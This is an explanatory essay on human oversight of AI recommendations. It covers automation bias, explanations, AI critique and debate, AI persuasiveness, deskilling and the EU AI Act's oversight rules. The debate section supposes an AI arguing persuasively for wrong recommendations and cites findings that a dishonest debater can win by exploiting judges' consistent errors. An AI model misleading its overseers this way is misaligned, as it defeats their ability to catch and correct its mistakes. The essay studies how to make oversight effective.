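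On this view, people rely too much on AI because checking its recommendations isn't worth the effort to them, and an explanation helps only if it makes checking much less work than solving the problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that one recommendation in five is wrong, and each wrong one that the claims handler catches saves her 30 minutes of trouble later. Checking a recommendation then saves her 6 minutes on average. Reading the whole file takes 20 minutes, so she approves the recommendation without checking it. If the explanation gives the page and line of the exclusion that the AI relied on, checking takes only 2 minutes and is worth doing.

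The same explanation would change nothing for a one-page claim, which she could check in 2 minutes anyway. It would also make no difference if only one recommendation in 50 were wrong, because a check would then be worth only 36 seconds of her time and she would skip even the short check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route always went through a wall.

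In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were much harder to follow and were no better than having no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a version with the route coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall followed the AI to a wrong exit. People also overrelied less when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

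These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable test. The explanation for every wrong suggestion contained a visible mistake, and anyone could recognise a line through a wall. A language model's explanation can be fluent and wrong without an obvious mistake. An overseer in an unfamiliar case may have the evidence but not know what a mistake would look like, as happened to many people who checked emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

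Even an explanation that is easy to check can mislead. The accounts clerk could have confirmed all of the AI's reasons for paying the supplier in a few minutes, but none of them showed who owned the new account. Designers can reduce this problem by including in the explanation what the reasons don't establish, or what evidence would change the recommendation. The clerk would then have something to check besides the AI's reasons.

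### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. The system shows the evidence for and against each possible answer, and the overseer decides. Because the system makes no recommendation, she can't simply approve one. An organisation that wanted to keep a recommendation could hide it until the overseer had made her own decision.

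*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) reviews earlier research on this and related designs. Le and colleagues (2024) found that evaluative AI reduced overreliance, and Ma and colleagues (2024) found that it improved accuracy when the AI performed poorly. Danry and colleagues (2023) turned explanations into questions, such as whether a given reason leads to a given conclusion, and people became better at spotting claims with faulty logic. Chiang and colleagues (2024) used an AI devil's advocate to argue against people's first decision.

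All these designs direct people's attention to arguments that an AI has made. Tian and colleagues instead wanted a system that would examine the person's own argument. They based it on the recognition/metacognition model that Cohen and colleagues had taught to officers, so their experiment comes closest so far to testing that method with AI assistance.

### An AI system that criticises the person's argument

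In the experiment, people predicted whether a house had sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000. They had eight facts about each house, such as its living area, age and kitchen quality. They then ticked the facts they had based their prediction on and rated their confidence.

The AI was a simple statistical model trained on past house sales, not a language model. It calculated how confident it would be in the person's prediction if it knew only the facts she had ticked. Then it added or removed one fact at a time and recalculated. For an added fact, the calculation was:

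change = P(her prediction | her facts and the new fact) − P(her prediction | her facts)

Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The system used these calculations to look for the three faults in Cohen's method:

- *Incompleteness*: adding a fact she left out would raise or lower the model's confidence in her prediction by more than 4 percentage points.
- *Unreliable evidence*: removing a fact she used would raise the model's confidence by more than 4 points.
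- *Conflict*: some of the facts, taken alone, would make a different price band more likely than the one-in-three chance of a random guess.

Suppose someone predicts a high price because the house is large and has two fireplaces. The model's confidence in that prediction is 60%, but it would fall to 45% if she also counted the poor kitchen. The system first prompts her to estimate how much the kitchen would change her own confidence. After she answers, it shows her that the model's confidence would fall by 15 points. It also shows how often similar houses in the records sold for a high price, so she can check the model as well as herself. She can then change her prediction or keep it.

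This is narrower than Cohen's method, which also looks for hidden assumptions. The model can find faults only among its eight facts. If a motorway has just opened next to the house, the model can't detect that everyone has left it out. It is therefore least useful when a case is unfamiliar to the AI system because something is missing from its data.

Tian and colleagues randomly assigned 402 people in the United States to four groups.

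| Group | People | What the AI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 104 | Nothing |
| Recommendation | 97 | A predicted price band, its confidence and the facts that counted most |
| Evidence | 97 | Evidence for and against each price band, but no prediction |
| Criticism | 104 | Questions and comments on the person's own argument, but no prediction |

The three groups with AI judged five houses alone, ten with its help and then five more alone. The model was right about 80% of the houses.

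On the ten houses, the recommendation and evidence groups were more accurate than the people working alone. The criticism group's accuracy did not differ reliably from any other group's. Judging from the rates of reliance, 64% to 70% of the recommendation group's answers were right, compared with 58% to 67% of the criticism group's. Nearly two thirds of the houses in the records were in the middle price band, so the researchers also calculated a score that gave each band equal weight. On that score, no group did reliably better than another.

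The criticism group did follow fewer of the model's mistakes, but it also missed more of its right answers.

| | Recommendation | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Final answer differed from the AI's when the AI was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it | 40.9% | 24.3% |

Tian and colleagues seem too generous in calling the system highly effective at reducing overreliance. The AI was wrong about two of ten houses and right about the other eight. The average person in the criticism group therefore followed about 0.25 fewer wrong answers and about 0.63 fewer right ones than the average person in the recommendation group.

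The signal detection measures described earlier also suggest that the criticism mostly changed people's readiness to depart from the AI's answer. The recommendation group had a d′ of about 0.39 and the criticism group about 0.47, so the two were almost equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion was 0.64 for the recommendation group and 0.34 for the criticism group, which means the criticism group was much readier to differ from the AI. These figures are rough because they are calculated from group averages, which hide differences between people.

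The criticism group also never saw the AI's prediction. Their "overreliance" is how often they gave the same wrong answer as a model whose prediction was hidden from them. Some of the reduction may have come from not having a recommendation to follow. The experiment had no group that received both a recommendation and criticism, so it can't show how the system would affect an overseer who has to approve or reject a recommendation she can see.

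Hiding the prediction is probably not the whole explanation, however, because the evidence group didn't see it either and still switched to the AI's answer in 39.3% of disagreements, nearly as often as people who saw a recommendation. They may have worked out the AI's answer from the evidence.

#### Learning and differences between people

Tian and colleagues also tested whether people got better at judging houses by themselves. They compared accuracy on the first five houses with accuracy on the last five, when the AI was gone, and found no significant difference between the groups. During the ten houses with AI, the criticism group's first answers seemed to improve most, but this could be chance, and the improvement didn't carry over to the last five. The researchers suggest that people may have been too tired by then to show what they had learned.

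This is the most direct evidence on whether such an aid teaches a skill, and it shows no sign of learning. It isn't strong evidence against the idea, because a test with five houses is very coarse and people used the system only ten times. The researchers also measured how well people predicted prices, not whether they had learned to criticise their own arguments. A person might learn to ask "What have I left out?" without becoming much better at pricing houses. A better test would withdraw the prompts gradually over several weeks and record whether people still looked for missing or conflicting evidence without them.

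The reduction in overreliance appeared among people who were at least somewhat familiar with the housing market, but not among those who knew little about it. It also appeared among people with a university degree and among those who called themselves very familiar with AI. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers made many such comparisons and the last one involved only about 66 people across the three groups with AI.

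The difference between people who knew more and less about housing is the most believable, because it fits the Army trial, in which training in argument most helped officers who already had arguments to offer. Someone who doesn't know whether a kitchen matters more than a fireplace will get little help from a question about it. This is discouraging for unfamiliar cases, where overseers often lack such knowledge.

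More surprisingly, people who were very familiar with AI tended to rely far too heavily on the plain recommendation. When given criticism, they did better than similar people working alone on the score that weighted the price bands equally, but much of the difference arose because those working alone did unusually badly.

Of 102 people in the criticism group who compared the system with a plain recommendation, 75 said they would prefer the recommendation and 22 preferred the criticism. Some valued having to think for themselves, while others found the amount of information confusing or said it made them doubt their answers. The criticism group rated the task's mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 in the recommendation group. Tian and colleagues suggest showing only the most serious fault and letting people skip the rest, or using the system to train people before they start real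 work.

### Two AI systems on opposite sides

An overseer could also watch two equally capable AI systems debate a recommendation, one arguing for it and the other against, and then decide which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The overseer may not be able to find the flaw in one system's argument, but may recognise it once the other system points it out.

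Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The judge is in much the same position as an overseer who asks a language model about its own recommendation.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In the same kind of setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that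 when the debaters had no hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question.

The hidden text matters because it lets the debaters tell the judge something new. An overseer can usually open the same file as the AI, but if it runs to 300 pages and she has ten minutes, she can't read most of it. Debate should therefore help more with a long file than with a short one she has already read.

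#### Debates about disputed facts

More recent studies have tested debate on factual questions that people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy with a single adviser. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, while their confidence after a debate was a better guide to whether they were right.

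Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. In five experiments with 507 people, participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read or took part in an exchange with AI and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

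Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so part of the rise could have come from people giving up a false belief and then guessing. An overseer who was right in 58% of such disputes would still let through many wrong recommendations.

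Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues had groups of judges read the debates and combined their answers by weighted voting. An organisation could do the same for its few most serious cases, though each would need several overseers. It could not safely replace them with a weaker AI judge, because debate seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate as a judge, although it made GPT-5.2 more accurate.

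Another of the experiments tested whether people learned something from a debate that they could apply to other claims. For example, someone who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s. The researchers would then ask about a different claim that depended on the same belief, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers, but their own statistical test found no evidence that the rise was more than chance. Even a real rise would show that people had corrected a particular belief, not that they had learned to judge arguments better.

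### When an opposing argument offsets persuasive skill

In debate, people have to decide between AI systems, which have become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

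The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

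The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. By then, the debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This coaching taught them to write longer messages with more factual claims, but it didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

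Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion on policy questions, which don't have a right answer in the way a diagnosis does, so their results don't show how often AI can persuade people of something false. But an AI arguing for a wrong recommendation could present the same large amount of information. The AI's advantage over human persuaders in the study was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), which suggests that overseers may be easier to persuade in unfamiliar cases.

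In these conversations, nobody argued the other side. A simple model with invented numbers shows what an opponent could change. Suppose a fair reading of the file puts the odds at 2 to 1 that a recommendation is wrong. An AI arguing for the recommendation is skilled enough to triple the odds in its favour, whether or not the recommendation is right. The odds are now 3 to 2 that it is right, and the overseer approves it. If an equally skilled opponent then triples the odds the other way, the two effects cancel. The odds return to the 2 to 1 that the evidence supports, and the overseer rejects the recommendation.

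If the overseer in the same model hears only an equally skilled critic that opposes every recommendation, the odds against each recommendation triple, whether it is good or bad. A recommendation with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour then looks probably wrong. The overseer would make fewer commission errors but reject more good advice, which is roughly what happened in the house price experiment. An organisation that wants only one critic should let that critic report that it found no serious fault.

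An opponent also fails to protect her if the two sides are unequal. If the opposing AI is a cheaper model that can raise the odds that the recommendation is wrong by only a quarter, they end at 2.5 to 3, and she still approves it. A debate should therefore use equally capable systems and give them the same space. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings are also a reason for a strict word limit on both sides, like the one in Carro and colleagues' debates, so that neither can win by making more claims than she can check. A word limit can still favour the side making false claims, because a claim made in ten words may take 100 to refute.

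The order of the arguments can also affect the overseer's decision. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. They also cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting errors that judges make consistently. In the model, this is like the overseer starting from the wrong odds, which cancelling out the debaters' skill does not correct.

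Debate is weakest when neither debater knows enough about the case. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. That condition may well hold if a case is new only to the overseer. If it is also new to the AI systems, two copies of the same model will probably share the same gaps, and their disagreement may hide a false assumption that both accept. Giving them opposite sides also implies that one of the two answers is right, which leaves out any third answer.

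The clerk handling the payment to the packaging supplier had a third option, which was to hold the money and phone the supplier. Two AI systems arguing for and against the payment might have alerted her that a thief could be involved, but neither could have verified who owned the account. A debate would help her most if the rules required each side to name a check that could prove it wrong, and she carried out those checks before deciding.

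## Keeping judgement sound in daily work

An overseer can do well on a course and still approve a wrong recommendation six months later that she would have caught in class. The course gave her a few dozen cases, many with wrong recommendations, and time to think about each. At work, errors are rare and the cases keep coming. Her own skill may fade while the AI does most of the reasoning, and she may have neither the authority to object nor any reward for doing so. Training changes only the users, while *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well.

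### Five errors in 500 cases

Suppose the claims handler reviews 500 recommendations a day and 1% of them are wrong. She catches 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones.

| | She accepts | She objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 470 | 25 | 495 |
| Wrong recommendations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The overseer makes 27 objections a day, and 25 of them are mistaken. She is eight times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one, so she isn't judging at random. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so most of her objections are to right ones even though she objects to only a small share of them.

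On accuracy alone, the company would seem better off without the handler. The AI alone is right in 495 cases, but together they are right in about 472 if all her objections stand. She makes about 12 needless objections for every error she catches, so her work is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless objection. That may well be true if a wrong refusal leaves a family unable to repair their house and a needless objection takes ten minutes of a colleague's time.

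Her colleagues will notice the 25 needless objections, because each one delays a claim that was ready to go, but they may never hear about the three errors she let through.

### Rare errors and too many cases

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with older automation. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six, while students without it, who had the same gauges and map, missed 0.2.

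The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. They even underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Expecting mistakes was therefore not enough to keep them looking for mistakes. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

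Better AI can make human reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort and were less likely to choose the AI's candidate automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

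Caseload adds to the problem. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the handler has 58 seconds for each of her 500 cases. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 cases and has no time for the other 404. Training in argument will not change that. With older automation, people checked less when they were hurried or had competing tasks, so a handler who also answers the phone will probably check even less.

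### Skill that fades with disuse

To catch a wrong recommendation, an overseer often has to work out the case herself. She gets less practice at this once an AI system supplies the answers.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who averaged 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

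A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which often happens by chance. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by only 3 among the 14 male doctors. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

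Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But if the AI does help doctors find adenomas, the low figure may also mean these patients had fewer of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

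A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

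Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the decline there may be temporary. If so, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Beginners may even benefit from learning with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among doctors who had trained with it, but the study included only six doctors.

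#### Effects within minutes

Randomised experiments with a current chatbot give clearer evidence of cause, though over a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 to help with a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. Others worked alone throughout. The table shows results for the last three problems in the two better-controlled experiments.

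| | Had used AI | Had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Fractions: skipped | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension: solved | 76% | 89% |
| Reading comprehension: skipped | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipped fraction problems. In the fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

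People don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, and the group without AI had just worked through 11 problems, so some of its advantage was probably practice that the AI users had missed. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and Liu and colleagues tested them only immediately afterwards. The experiments therefore show a quick drop in performance and, at least in reading, in persistence, but not whether either drop lasts.

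*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. In a later summary of his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that reliance grew over time when help was designed for speed, especially when it took the form of direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Overseers are in a similar position to the people who received answers, because a recommendation is an answer. A company that measures only overseers' speed would notice the benefit of such a design long before the harm.

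People may not notice their judgement getting worse. In a four-week study, the MIT Media Lab found that a chatbot raised people's accuracy in judging news by about 21 percentage points while they used it. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports that by the fourth week the 67 participants did 15.3% worse on new items without help, and that about a quarter of them still believed they had improved. An overseer's impression of her own skill is therefore a poor substitute for a test.

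### Accountability and authority

There is some evidence that making overseers answer for their decisions helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using older automation made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who thought the aid was there to relieve them of responsibility made more errors.

It may be hard to create a sense of accountability in professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable they made pilots during simulated flights, and this had no significant effect on performance. Yet pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. The experimenters' instructions may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions every day.

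What people are accountable for also matters. If the handler is judged on the number of claims she closes, she has a reason to approve quickly. If her manager reviews her objections but not her approvals, she learns only to avoid needless objections. She may be able to cut these from 25 to 5 a day just by objecting less often, which would improve her record while letting more errors through.

An overseer also needs the power to stop a recommendation from being carried out. If a manager routinely overrules her, or a payment goes out while she waits for a reply, arguing her case better will make no difference.

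### What an organisation can do

To make up for the shortage of errors, an organisation can plant some. Software mixes a few recommendations known to be wrong into the day's cases, records whether the overseer catches them, and then shows her the result. It cancels any she has approved before they take effect. Five planted errors a day would double the number of errors the handler encounters and add only 1% to her caseload. After 20 working days she would have reviewed 100 planted errors. If she caught 40, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 30% and 50%, a much better estimate than the company could make from real errors, most of which it never discovers.

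The evidence that planted errors keep people alert is indirect. Students in Reichenbach and colleagues' simulation were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had encountered one at the start of the session, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in more effort when their AI was worse. Overseers may learn to recognise planted errors, so the people who write them need to keep inventing new kinds. Even then, planted errors have to be ones that somebody already understands, so a high score for catching them is only weak evidence of how well overseers will judge unfamiliar cases.

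#### Practice, refreshers and feedback

Regularly handling cases without AI gives overseers practice and shows whether their skill is declining. Di Santi and Florida propose measuring the rate of change by dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between tests. If the handler gets 60 of 100 claims right by herself in January and 54 in July, her rate of change is −1 percentage point a month. With only 100 claims in each test, a drop of that size could easily be chance, so the company should combine the results of many handlers before drawing a conclusion.

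Such practice may not be enough to prevent a decline. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it.

Refresher sessions are a reasonable precaution, since the American trials of training in argument did not test whether its benefits lasted. Another of Skitka's experiments offers some guidance on their content. She gave 144 students different instructions for the flight simulation, which had six opportunities for each kind of error. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made 2.6 commission errors on average, against 3.8 for those given ordinary instructions, but their omission errors did not fall. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference,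 and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each one. A refresher should therefore explain how the errors happen and let people practise catching them. The organisation could hold one whenever overseers start to miss more planted errors or the developer updates the AI.

Overseers also need to learn how their decisions turned out, and feedback on overrides alone would mislead them. The handler would learn that 25 of her 27 objections were mistaken but not that she had approved three errors, so she would reasonably conclude that she should object less. Checking a random sample of her approvals would correct this only slowly. She approves about 473 recommendations a day, three of them wrong, so a daily sample of 20 would turn up one error about every eight working days. Planted errors would give her feedback much sooner.

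#### Caseload, second reviewers and escalation

At five minutes a case, 500 cases would take more than five overseers working eight hours each. A company that can't afford them could have the handler properly examine only some cases, such as those with high stakes or unusual features. She should also examine a random sample of the rest, because a rule for choosing cases will miss kinds of error that nobody anticipated. The case for a limit rests mainly on research with older automation, which shows that time pressure and competing tasks do harm but doesn't establish how many cases are too many.

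Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. In theory, two people who each caught 40% of errors independently would together catch 64%. The partners in the experiment watched the same display, and the second also had multiplication problems to do. Skitka also cites research in which people put in less effort in a group than alone.

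Two reviewers should therefore decide without seeing each other's answers. However, if an objection from either one stops a claim, needless objections would nearly double to about 48 a day. Having the second person check only the handler's 27 objections would take less work and remove many of the needless ones, but it wouldn't catch the three errors she approved.

An overseer who can't decide on a case should be able to put it on hold as easily as she can approve it, and a colleague with the time and authority to investigate should then take it over. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting them took extra work, which supports making the hold easy. An overseer will have a reason not to use it if cases on hold count against her daily target. Studies of escalation itself would be needed to show whether the right cases reach the colleague, who would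 soon be overloaded if every overseer passed on every doubt.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

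The Act requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

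Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard. Students in Skitka's study made fewer commission errors when they knew about the bias, but they still made 2.6 out of a possible six on average, and they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* criticises Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. It also warns that better average performance can hide rare, severe failures.

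### Whether oversight can excuse a flawed system

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't reliably catch a system's mistakes, their approval makes it look safer than it is. An organisation may then adopt a system that it couldn't have justified without the promise of human review.

The claims handler, for example, would approve about 750 wrong recommendations in a year of 250 working days, with less than a minute to consider each. Under such oversight, which Spatola calls "procedural theater", the company could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every recommendation, and it might blame her for the mistakes.

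An organisation can test oversight before relying on it. Wang and Baiocchi describe running a system silently, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. The organisation would learn how handlers and the AI each perform on the same cases. It could then show the recommendations to some randomly chosen handlers for long enough that habits form, and measure how many of the AI's errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

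If the handlers catch two errors in five, the company knows that human review will miss the other three. It can then ask whether it would accept a system that made those three errors with no one checking. If not, it has to improve the system, restrict it to cases where it makes fewer errors, give the handlers more time, or not use it.

Testing can expose oversight that an organisation merely assumes to be effective, but a test can be too easy. A company that has already paid for a system has a reason to test well-rested overseers on familiar errors, so someone independent should design the test. The company also has to keep testing after it starts using the system, because results become outdated as the overseers' habits, the cases and the AI change. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.
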